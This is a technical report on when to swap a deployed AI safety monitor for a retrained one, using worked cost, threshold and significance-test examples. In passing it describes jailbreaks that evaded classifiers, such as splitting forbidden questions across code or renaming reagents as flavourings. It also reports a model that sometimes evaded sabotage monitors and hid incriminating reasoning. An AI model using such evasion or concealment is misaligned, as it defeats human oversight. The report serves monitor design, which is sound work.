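# When to Replace a Deployed AI Monitor with a Retrained Candidate: Rare Harms, Unequal Error Costs and Evasion

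## What a monitor does and what changes when it is replaced

An AI monitor is a classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and flags those it classifies as harmful. Developers of large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests and use monitors as a second line of defence. Determined users still find wordings that get past the refusals (jailbreaks), and a model acting on a computer by itself can do damage nobody asked for.

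Monitors change often. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse with every model launch since February 2026, and it added a new kind of classifier for GPT-5.6. Whenever a retrained version (the candidate) becomes available, the monitor's owner has to decide whether it should replace the version in use (the incumbent). Often neither is better at everything, because the one that catches more harm may also raise more false alarms, and the two rarely catch exactly the same cases.

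### Where monitors sit and what follows a flag

The simplest place for a monitor is in front of the model, where it reads only what users send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a monitor of this sort, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts to Google's Gemini model. It is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas using a second language model of comparable size to read every prompt could double that cost.

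Harm cannot always be detected from the prompt alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to run one classifier on prompts and another on answers, each in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers evaded both. Some split a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Anthropic's later classifier reads the answer together with the prompt and reassesses both as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway.

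A monitor for agents, AI systems that run commands, edit files and call other software, needs to watch what the system does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor on the company's coding agent. File reads and edits inside the user's project go through unchecked, but the monitor must approve shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions before they run. The monitor is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a bad action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, describes a monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This monitor runs alongside the agent instead of checking actions in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur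 before it intervenes.

The consequences of a flag vary just as much. In Claude Code, the agent is told why its action was blocked and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. Anthropic argues that false alarms are tolerable under this design because each one usually leads to a single retry. When one of OpenAI's activation classifiers fires, the system pauses the output, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. If an agent shows signs of serious misbehaviour, the system can end the whole conversation, and inside the company it pages staff who can stop the workload. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds may face deeper automated review, then manual review, and in the worst cases a ban. A count of false alarms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these consequences follows.

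### Thresholds and error rates

Many monitors return a score and flag every case that scores at or above a threshold set by the owner. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Some monitors are language models that answer yes or no, and the owner can shift this balance only by rewording the instructions. Kramár and colleagues tried nine reworded sets of instructions and found that none both missed fewer harmful cases and flagged fewer harmless ones than their original.

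The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (false alarms), and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag (misses). Together, these rates make up the monitor's operating point. In the Claude Code monitor, the operating point depends heavily on whether one stage or both are running. The first stage, a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. The second stage reconsiders the flagged actions using written reasoning. With both stages running, the false-positive rate was 0.4% and the false-negative rate was 17%. The false-positive rate was measured on 10,000 actions and the false-negative rate on only 52, so the false-negative rate is much less certain.

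Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The prevalence, or base rate, is the harmful share of all cases, here 0.01%. The incumbent catches 80 of the harmful actions and raises 5,000 false alarms. The candidate catches 85 and raises 7,000.

| Measure | Meaning | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | Share of harmful actions not flagged | 20% | 15% |
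| False-positive rate | Share of harmless actions flagged | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| Precision | Share of flags that fall on harmful actions | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions sorted correctly | 99.50% | 99.30% |

A human reviewer would notice a monitor's precision. The incumbent raises 5,080 flags a day, of which 80 are correct, so its precision is about 1.6%. The candidate raises 7,085, of which 85 are correct, so its precision is about 1.2%. On average, a reviewer would go through about 64 of the incumbent's flags to find one harmful action, and about 83 of the candidate's.

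These figures look dreadful, but they say more about the traffic than about either monitor. If p is the prevalence, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR].

If 1% of actions were harmful instead of 0.01%, and the incumbent kept the same error rates, it would catch 8,000 harmful actions and raise about 4,950 false alarms, giving a precision of about 62%. The owner can therefore learn almost nothing about precision on live traffic from precision measured on a test set that is half attacks.

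Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because choosing by it would mean switching monitoring off. A monitor that never flags anything gets all 999,900 harmless actions right and only the 100 harmful ones wrong, so it is 99.99% accurate, which is higher than both real monitors.

Researchers also compare classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is convenient when comparing designs but a drawback when choosing between two monitors in use. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.99, on average 1% of harmless cases still score above a randomly chosen harmful one, which is about 10,000 actions a day in the invented company. Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ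 sharply in the narrow range of thresholds where the false-positive rate is tolerable, which is the only range the owner will use.

None of these measures shows whether the two monitors catch the same actions. In the example, both catch 75 of the harmful actions, the incumbent alone catches 5, the candidate alone catches 10, and both miss 10. Among harmless actions, 4,000 trigger both monitors, 1,000 only the incumbent and 3,000 only the candidate. Replacing the incumbent would therefore add ten catches and lose five, for a net gain of five. A case is discordant if one monitor flags it and the other does not, and the statistical tests for comparing two monitors on the same data use these cases. A negative flip is a discordant case that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong. There are 3,005 of these a day: 5 harmful actions that would get through and 3,000 harmless ones that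 would raise an alarm.

Losses of this kind occur in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hardened its agent monitor after Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attacked it. Apollo then tested the hardened monitor on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old monitor had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

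### What a replacement can change

A replacement may leave the classifier as it is and alter only the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. At first they gave misses a weight of 1, found far too many of them, and raised the weight to 5. For the probe design they eventually selected, misses on short attack prompts fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, and false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%. (The same formula also picked the best of many training runs, so the threshold may not account for the whole shift.)

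Any retraining changes a classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, even when the developer alters nothing on purpose. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data, because individual runs varied substantially. New training data can change a probe's performance far more. One of their designs, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks placed inside very long ones. A probe of the same type that had also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3%, but it flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, where the first had flagged none, and cost 22 times as much to train.

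Developers can also change what information the monitor receives. Anthropic hardened its agent monitor mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state it is in. A command that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

Sometimes the guarded model changes rather than the monitor. An activation probe depends on the internal states of the model it guards, and activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. An owner who upgrades the guarded model cannot simply reuse the old probe. A monitor that reads text will still run after an upgrade, but its error rates may change even if nobody has modified it. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information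 into its chain of thought, which makes any monitor that looks for it there less useful.

### The choices open to the owner

The owner can keep the incumbent, replace it, change a threshold, or run both monitors together. The incumbent's faults are familiar. In the example, replacing it would add five catches a day but also 2,000 false alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the counts don't measure.

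The owner can also change either monitor's threshold. An owner who wants the candidate without the extra alarms can raise its threshold until it flags only 5,000 harmless actions, as the incumbent does. How many of its 85 catches the candidate would still make depends on the scores, not just the counts above, so the owner would have to rerun the comparison at the new threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This kept any classifier from looking more robust merely because it refused more of those conversations. The owner can also lower the incumbent's threshold and see whether it reaches 85 catches while flagging fewer harmless actions than the candidate.

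Running both monitors requires a rule for combining them. If a flag from either one counts, the company in the example catches 90 harmful actions and gets 8,000 false alarms. If both must flag an action, it catches 75 and gets 4,000 false alarms. OpenAI uses an either-one rule in the first tier of its misuse monitoring, where newer activation classifiers run alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and a more capable model examines whatever any of them flags. Another option is to take a weighted average of the monitors' scores. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate language-model classifier this way, and the pair did better than either alone. They attribute the gain to the two making more independent errors than a pair of language-model classifiers does. Combining two near-copies of one monitor would help less, and the company would still have to pay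 for the second.

In the example, a random sample of 10,000 actions contains one harmful case on average, so evidence about misses builds up slowly. A miss can mean a wiped production database, while a false alarm means a moment's delay, so it makes no sense to add the two kinds of error together. Some of those being monitored also work against the monitor. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks, so a false-negative rate measured on cooperative cases may not hold against an opponent trying to avoid detection.

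## Comparing two monitors by the expected cost of their errors

In the invented company, replacing the incumbent would prevent 5 misses a day but cause 2,000 more false alarms. Expected cost puts the two kinds of error on one scale.

### The cost formula and the break-even ratio

Let p be the prevalence, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. A monitor's expected cost per case is

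p × C_M × FNR + (1 − p) × C_F × FPR.

The first term is the chance that a case is harmful, times the chance that the monitor misses it, times the cost of a miss. The second term is the chance that a case is harmless, times the chance that the monitor flags it, times the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions have no cost.

To choose between two monitors, the owner needs only the cost ratio, r = C_M / C_F. If the candidate misses less and raises more false alarms, it is the cheaper monitor when

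r > (1 − p)(FPR of candidate − FPR of incumbent) / [p(FNR of incumbent − FNR of candidate)].

The right-hand side is the break-even cost ratio, which is 2,000 / 5 = 400 in the example. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the candidate saves the company the equivalent of 3,000 false alarms a day. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the candidate adds the equivalent of 1,500 false alarms a day.

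The same calculation applies to the two versions of the Claude Code monitor described earlier. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). Adding the second stage, which reduces false alarms but increases misses, would then lower the expected cost unless a miss were more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio that large could be reasonable, since a false alarm usually leads only to a retry.

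Prevalence matters as much as the error rates. If the error rates stay the same but 1 action in 1,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, the candidate prevents 50 more misses a day for about the same 2,000 extra alarms, and the break-even ratio falls to about 40. At 1 in 100,000, it prevents one more miss every two days, and the ratio rises to about 4,000. Two companies with identical monitors and identical views about harm could therefore reach opposite decisions and both be right. If an owner knows the prevalence only to within a factor of ten, the break-even ratio is at least that uncertain, and sampling error in the rates adds to the uncertainty.

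Switching has its own cost, which includes deployment work, new thresholds and the disruption of unfamiliar alarms. If K is that one-off cost and n is the number of cases the candidate will handle before something else replaces it, the owner should switch when

n × [p × C_M × (FNR of incumbent − FNR of candidate) − (1 − p) × C_F × (FPR of candidate − FPR of incumbent)] > K.

Suppose switching costs as much as 30,000 false alarms. Spread over 30 days, that adds the equivalent of 1,000 false alarms a day to the candidate's cost and raises the break-even ratio from 400 to 600. Spread over 300 days, it raises the ratio only to 420. A company that replaces its monitor every month should therefore require a larger improvement from each candidate than one that replaces it every year.

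Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, use the same cost formula and point out two of its assumptions. One is that every error of a given kind costs the same. In the example, the candidate catches ten harmful actions that the deployed monitor misses, but misses five that the deployed monitor catches. If those five are on average twice as damaging as the ten, the total damage from misses stays the same, and no cost ratio can justify the candidate's extra alarms.

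The other assumption is that costs add up, which fails when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the company's staff can read 6,000 flags a day. With the incumbent, they can read all 5,080 flags and find all 80 harmful actions among them. The candidate raises 7,085 flags, and if the staff read 6,000 of them at random, they find about 72 of the 85 harmful actions it flagged. The company would then be worse off with the candidate however much a miss costs, unless the staff could read the highest-scoring flags first. Drummond and Holte treat a fixed workforce as a separate problem, in which the owner picks the classifier that captures the most true cases within the number of flags the workforce can handle.

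### Keeping both monitors

The company could also run both monitors under one of the two combining rules described earlier. The table gives daily costs for all four options, in units of one false alarm.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost if r = 100 | r = 250 | r = 400 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if both flag | 25 | 4,000 | 6,500 | 10,250 | 14,000 | 29,000 |
| Incumbent alone | 20 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 25,000 |
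| Candidate alone | 15 | 7,000 | 8,500 | 10,750 | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| Flag if either flags | 10 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,500 | 12,000 | 18,000 |

If we ignore the expense of running a second monitor, "both" has the lowest expected cost of the four options below a cost ratio of 200, the incumbent alone has the lowest from 200 to 300, and "either" has the lowest above 300. The candidate alone never has the lowest. At a ratio of 400 it ties with the incumbent, and an owner who compared only those two would miss that the expected cost of "either" is 1,000 lower.

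If the company used the incumbent on a random half of its actions and the "either" rule on the other half, it would expect 15 misses and 6,500 false alarms a day, which is as many misses as the candidate and 500 fewer false alarms. This mixture therefore has a lower expected cost than the candidate, whatever the cost ratio. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the two rules' costs, so at least one of the rules must also have a lower expected cost than the candidate.

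The company should not actually toss that coin, because an attacker can resend a request until the weaker rule happens to handle it. Kramár and colleagues warn against randomised monitoring for this reason.

Running costs can change the ranking. The "both" rule costs little to run because the second monitor reads only the actions the first has flagged, about 5,000 a day. Under the "either" rule, the second monitor must read nearly all of the million. At a cost ratio of 1,000, "either" saves the equivalent of 4,000 false alarms a day compared with the candidate alone, so it is worth using if the second monitor costs less than that to run.

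The comparison should also include having no monitor. The company would then have 100 misses and no false alarms, a lower expected cost than under any of the four rules if a miss costs less than about 53 false alarms. Drummond and Holte found that researchers easily overlook this check. They approximately reproduced a published experiment that tested classifiers at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At ratios of 5 and 10 to 1, none of the reproduced classifiers did better than trivially putting every case in the same class.

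### Setting the thresholds before comparing

The candidate's five extra catches may come mostly from a looser threshold rather than from the retraining. Suppose that when its threshold is tightened until it raises 5,000 false alarms, as many as the incumbent, it catches 78 harmful actions to the incumbent's 80. The candidate is then the worse monitor at that number of false alarms.

The owner should then loosen the incumbent's threshold until it produces 7,000 false alarms. If the incumbent catches 86 harmful actions at that threshold, it beats the candidate at both false-alarm counts, and the owner can get the extra catches just by changing the threshold. If it catches only 83, the candidate is better at 7,000 false alarms and worse at 5,000, and the choice again depends on the cost ratio.

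There are two fair ways to compare monitors whose thresholds the owner can adjust. If the owner has a cost ratio, they can find the threshold that minimises each monitor's expected cost and compare the two minimum costs. If users or reviewers will tolerate only a fixed number of alarms, the owner can set each monitor's threshold to produce that number and compare the misses. Comparing the monitors at their original thresholds mostly measures the choices of whoever set them. Copying the incumbent's threshold to the candidate is no better, since the same score can correspond to a different false-positive rate after an update.

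If a score were an accurate probability of harm, the owner could calculate the threshold instead of searching for it. Flagging every case whose probability exceeded C_F / (C_F + C_M), which is about 0.25% at a cost ratio of 400, would minimize the expected cost. Drummond and Holte tried the equivalent rule with a standard classifier on sonar data. Over large parts of the range of costs, it did considerably worse than putting every case in one class. Picking the threshold that performed best on data worked far better. However, a threshold looks better on the data used to pick it than on new cases, so the owner needs fresh cases to measure the final error rates.

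### Crossing curves and AUROC

A monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases it catches against its false-positive rate at every threshold. A monitor whose curve lies above the other's everywhere is the better choice at any cost ratio. When the curves cross, each monitor is better over part of the range. This happens in the case where the incumbent catches 80 and 83 at the two budgets and the candidate catches 78 and 85.

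Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives a reason to expect the curves to cross. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare versions with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to lie above the other throughout. He cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one dataset. His argument applies to a retrained monitor and its predecessor because they are usually very similar.

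AUROC averages the share of harmful cases caught over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but the company in the example could hardly tolerate a rate above 1%. If one monitor catches 20 percentage points more of the harmful cases than another at every rate up to 1%, its AUROC rises by only 0.002. The other monitor could still have the higher AUROC if it caught 0.3 points more over the remaining 99% of the range.

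In his main objection, Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to averaging a classifier's minimum cost over a distribution of possible cost ratios, and that the classifier's own scores determine that distribution. Comparing two monitors by AUROC therefore assumes one set of costs for the incumbent and another for the candidate, although a wiped database does the same harm whichever monitor missed it. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's charge that AUROC is incoherent and offer an interpretation that avoids the problem. The dispute matters little to a monitor's owner, because even a coherent average over all thresholds gives most of its weight to thresholds the owner would never use.

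### When the owner does not know the costs

Hand calls the relative costs of errors "typically extremely difficult to determine", even in finance. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare classifiers without knowing these costs exactly.

Drummond and Holte's cost curves show the comparison for every possible figure at once. They combine prevalence and costs into a single quantity between 0 and 1,

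x = p × C_M / [p × C_M + (1 − p) × C_F],

and plot each classifier's expected cost against it, as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. At a fixed threshold the plot is a straight line, with height FPR at x = 0 and FNR at x = 1. In the example, a cost ratio of 400 gives x = 0.038, where the incumbent's line and the candidate's line cross at a height of 1.25%. To the left of the crossing the incumbent is cheaper, and to the right the candidate is. A monitor with an adjustable threshold has one line per threshold, and the lowest line at each x is its best performance there.

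The owner can mark the plausible range on the horizontal axis and check whether the monitors' lines cross within it. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, cost ratios from 100 to 1,000 correspond to x from about 0.01 to 0.09, so only the left-hand tenth of the plot matters. If one monitor's line is lower throughout that range, the owner can choose between them without settling the exact costs. The plot assumes that error rates stay the same when prevalence changes, which is doubtful if harm becomes more common because attackers have found a new method.

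Medical statisticians deal with the same difficulty by asking the decision-maker a different question. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin, who proposed it for deciding whether a prediction model is worth using on patients. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile. The net benefit of a model is

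(1 − FNR) × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, meaning that probability divided by one minus itself. For a monitor, w is one divided by the cost ratio. An owner who would want a flag on any action with at least a 1 in 251 chance of being harmful is implying a cost ratio of 250. At that ratio the incumbent's 80 catches, less 5,000 / 250 for its false alarms, give a net benefit equal to 60 free catches per million actions. The candidate's net benefit is 85 − 28 = 57.

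At any given cost ratio, net benefit ranks monitors in the same order as expected cost, so its advantage lies in what the owner has to estimate. Some people who cannot assign a cost to a miss can say how many flags they would check to find one harmful action, though they would still have to decide this for harms they have rarely seen. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to a formula by the philosopher C. S. Peirce that weighs the profit from correct predictions against the loss from false ones, and acknowledges that in most applications nobody can measure either.

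Net benefit also helps when a monitor ranks cases well but its scores are unreliable as probabilities. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer at biopsy, one of which had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but somewhat inaccurate predicted risks. A doctor who treats above a fixed risk would apply such a model at the wrong threshold. Net benefit reflects that error because it counts the resulting decisions, whereas AUROC does not because it depends only on the order of the scores.

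Hand's alternative to AUROC, the H-measure, averages each classifier's minimum cost over the same spread of cost ratios. Hand's default spread is symmetric around equal costs, a choice he admits is partly arbitrary. This default suits a monitor for rare harms very badly, because it puts less than a ten-thousandth of its weight on cost ratios above 200, where the company in the example has to decide. In the manual for their H-measure software, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a later default for heavily unbalanced data and let users supply their own spread. An owner with any idea of the costs should supply one.

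To compare two monitors at fixed thresholds when the cost of a false alarm is known, the owner needs only the average of the plausible cost ratios, weighted by their probability, because each monitor's expected cost rises linearly with the ratio. Suppose the owner thinks a miss almost always costs as much as 100 false alarms, but has a 1% chance of costing as much as 50,000. The average ratio is 599, which is above the break-even ratio of 400, so the candidate has the lower expected cost even though there is a 99% chance that the incumbent would be cheaper. The decision then depends almost entirely on the owner's guess about a rare catastrophe.

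### Minimising cost or limiting one error

An owner who distrusts such guesses can cap one error rate and minimise the other, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) treats false negatives as the more severe error, so it caps their rate and then looks for the lowest false-positive rate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the version that caps the false-positive rate.

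The cap can reverse the decision. If the company will accept no more than 15% misses, it must exclude the incumbent and the "both" rule. Of the remaining two options, the candidate raises fewer false alarms than the "either" rule, so the company would choose the candidate, even though it did not have the lowest expected cost at any cost ratio. If the company instead allows at most 5,000 false alarms a day, it would choose the incumbent.

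The argument for limiting the miss rate is that the owner doesn't have to estimate the cost of a disaster. A company may be unable to say what a leaked customer database would cost and still be sure that it won't deploy a monitor that misses more than one attack in seven. Minimising total cost doesn't guarantee that the monitor will meet such a limit. With enough harmless traffic, the threshold with the lowest total cost can miss most of the harm, because catching more of it would add false alarms that cost more than the avoided misses.

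Those who prefer to minimise expected cost reply that a cap on the false-negative rate also implies a trade-off between false alarms and misses, but leaves it unstated. When the company tightens its cap from 15% to 10% and moves from the candidate to the "either" rule, it accepts 1,000 more false alarms to prevent 5 misses, or 200 per miss. If tightening the cap again added 50,000 false alarms to prevent 5 more misses, the company would have to accept 10,000 per miss, whether or not that was worthwhile. The cap also does not adjust for prevalence. At a 15% false-negative rate, the company lets through 15 harmful actions a day when 100 occur and 150 when 1,000 occur.

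Defenders of limits can answer that an error cost nobody can justify is no better than an unjustified limit, and that a limit is at least easy to audit. This answer is good for false alarms but weaker for misses. The true error rates are unknown, so an owner can at best hope for a method that keeps to the limit with high probability, as *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains. If the owner sets the threshold so that a sample just meets the limit, the true rate will exceed it about half the time. The owner therefore has to leave a safety margin, and the fewer harmful cases there are, the wider that margin must be for misses.

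Kramár and colleagues tried hard cutoffs on false-positive rates when scoring their probes for Gemini, but dropped the cutoffs because a monitor's score jumped when it crossed one, which made the results confusing. A reasonable compromise is to keep hard limits only for fixed constraints, such as the number of flags staff can read, and to compare the expected cost of errors among monitors that meet them.

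### What Google's weights imply

Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 on misses, 50 on false alarms on ordinary traffic, and 2 on false alarms on hard harmless cases, which are legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary users but can accept an occasional flag on a hard case. They also cite rarity, writing that "true negatives are very rare", where "true negatives" presumably means attacks.

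The weights seem to treat a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a miss. They do not, because they multiply rates and not events. One percentage point on the false-positive rate applies to nearly all traffic, while one point on the false-negative rate applies only to the few harmful prompts. Minimising 50 × FPR + 5 × FNR gives the same threshold as minimising expected cost when

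p × C_M / [(1 − p) × C_F] = 5 / 50,

so the implied cost ratio is r = 0.1 × (1 − p) / p. If half of all prompts were attacks, a miss would count for a tenth of a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1% it counts for about 10 false alarms, at 1 in 10,000 for about 1,000, and at 1 in a million for about 100,000. Nobody can tell from the weights alone how seriously Google takes a missed attack, since the paper does not give the prevalence of attacks on Gemini. Another company that copied the weights would be adopting a cost ratio set by its own traffic.

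The weight of 2 works the same way. If hard harmless prompts are 4% as common as ordinary ones, weights of 2 and 50 treat a false alarm in either group equally. If they are only 0.1% as common, each false alarm on a security professional counts as much as 40 on ordinary users, the reverse of the paper's stated aim. This weight did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data contained only ordinary traffic and attacks, but it did affect the final scores that Kramár and colleagues used to compare monitors.

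The weight chosen for those final scores changed the ranking of two monitors, the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had a threshold to adjust. Flash missed fewer attacks, and Pro raised fewer false alarms. With a weight of 5 on misses, Flash had the better overall score, 2.04% against 2.21%. With the earlier weight of 1, Pro was ahead, 0.94% against 1.32%. The published error rates imply that the two would tie at a weight of about 3.7, so anyone choosing between them needed to know whether their own weight on misses should be above or below that figure.

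### The cost of waiting and the cost of change

A separate line of research is about when a company should retrain a model at all. It treats retraining as a one-time expense that avoids the errors an ageing model would go on making.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, express the cost of retraining and the cost of wrong predictions in the same unit. If five seconds of training are worth 150 wrong predictions to a company, each second is worth 30 wrong predictions. Their algorithm retrains once the estimated cost of keeping the old model passes a threshold learned from past data. One version uses the cost on the latest batch of data, and another uses the total cost since the last retraining. Their estimate counts only deterioration on cases the model has to judge, so a firm that prices only mansions gains nothing by retraining when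 the price of studio flats changes. A monitor's owner has to apply that lesson carefully, since an attack absent from this month's traffic may arrive next month.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on how often retraining is worthwhile. Let T be the number of periods ahead, α the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L the most that one further round of data changes the average error. The best schedule then retrains at most T − √(α/L) times. Over twelve monthly periods with L = 0.01, the limit is two retrainings if α = 1 and none if α = 1.5. The average error has to weight each error by its cost. The candidate in the example makes more errors than the incumbent, so no schedule would adopt it if all errors counted equally.

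Both teams criticise the common practice of retraining whenever an alarm detects that the data have changed. These alarms ignore the cost of retraining, and in Regol and colleagues' experiments they triggered it far too often when it was expensive. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, instead proposes retraining when the probability that conditions have really changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. If retraining costs $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day, retraining pays when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. He concedes that the rule will not settle the matter if people cannot agree on the costs at all, though it will show them what they disagree about.

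An owner who has already paid to train a candidate still has to weigh the cost of deploying it, the risk that it is worse than it looks, and the cost of keeping the incumbent while finding out. Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, and the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the candidate will save the equivalent of 3,000 false alarms a day, as the test figures suggest, and a 20% chance that it will cost 6,000 a day more than the incumbent. Switching now would save 1,200 a day on average. A ten-day test that showed whether the candidate was better would forgo that saving for ten days but raise the average to 2,400 a day afterwards, because the owner would switch only if the candidate was better. The test is worth running if the candidate would otherwise serve for more than 20 days, assuming that nobody would discover without the test that the candidate was worse. If attackers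 have already found a gap in the incumbent that the candidate closes, each day of testing costs more, and the owner has less time to test.

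## What statistical tests on labelled cases can establish

So far, this report has treated the counts for the invented company as the monitors' true performance. A real owner has only a sample of cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the candidate catches 85 of the 100 harmful actions in the sample and the incumbent catches 80, the incumbent could still catch more of the next 100. Statistical tests measure how easily chance alone could produce a lead as large as the candidate's.

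### Scoring both monitors on the same cases

Some harmful actions are much harder to spot than others. If the company tested each monitor on a separate sample, one monitor might get more of the hard cases, and part of the difference in results would be due to luck. To detect a fall in the false-negative rate from 20% to 15%, the company would need about 906 harmful cases for each monitor, or 1,812 in all. It would need only about 470 in all if it tested both monitors on the same cases.

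An analyst can still lose this advantage by treating the two results as independent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, studied how to detect when a compressed language model does worse than the original. They estimate that in typical comparisons this mistake overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

A case that both monitors catch adds one to both scores, and a case that both miss adds nothing to either. Only discordant cases can put one monitor ahead, and McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only those. If the monitors were equally good at catching harm, each discordant harmful case would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. In the example, 10 favour the candidate and 5 favour the incumbent. The probability that 15 fair tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction,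 is

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 + 3,003) / 2¹⁵ = 0.30.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if this p-value is below 0.05, so the candidate's lead is far from significant. But this doesn't show that the monitors are equally good, because the data are compatible with the candidate being right in anywhere from 38% to 88% of the harmful cases on which the two disagree (a 95% confidence interval).

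The exact test is conservative with small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Here it gives 0.21. The mid-p test needed fewer cases than the exact test, and in all 9,595 scenarios in the paper it found a difference between equal alternatives at most 5% of the time.

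*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact test cannot give a significant result with five or fewer discordant cases. Even if all five favour the same monitor, p = 0.06. At the example's rate of disagreement, the company would need 40 harmful cases, or 400,000 randomly drawn actions, to expect six discordant ones.

The owner should test harmful and harmless cases separately, as *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing medical tests, recommends for diseased and healthy patients. A pooled test would compare 3,005 cases that only the incumbent classified correctly with 1,010 that only the candidate did. The candidate would look decisively worse, but only because it is less accurate overall, and a monitor that never flags anything would be more accurate overall than either.

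### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Let b be the share of harmful cases that only the candidate catches and c the share that only the incumbent catches. The number of harmful cases needed is

n = [z₁√(b + c) + z₂√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²,

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. A dental trial protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, uses the same formula. With b = 0.10 and c = 0.05, it gives 469 harmful cases, of which about 70 would be discordant. A slightly different formula in Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, gives 459. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to draw and label about 4.7 million random actions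 to find that many.

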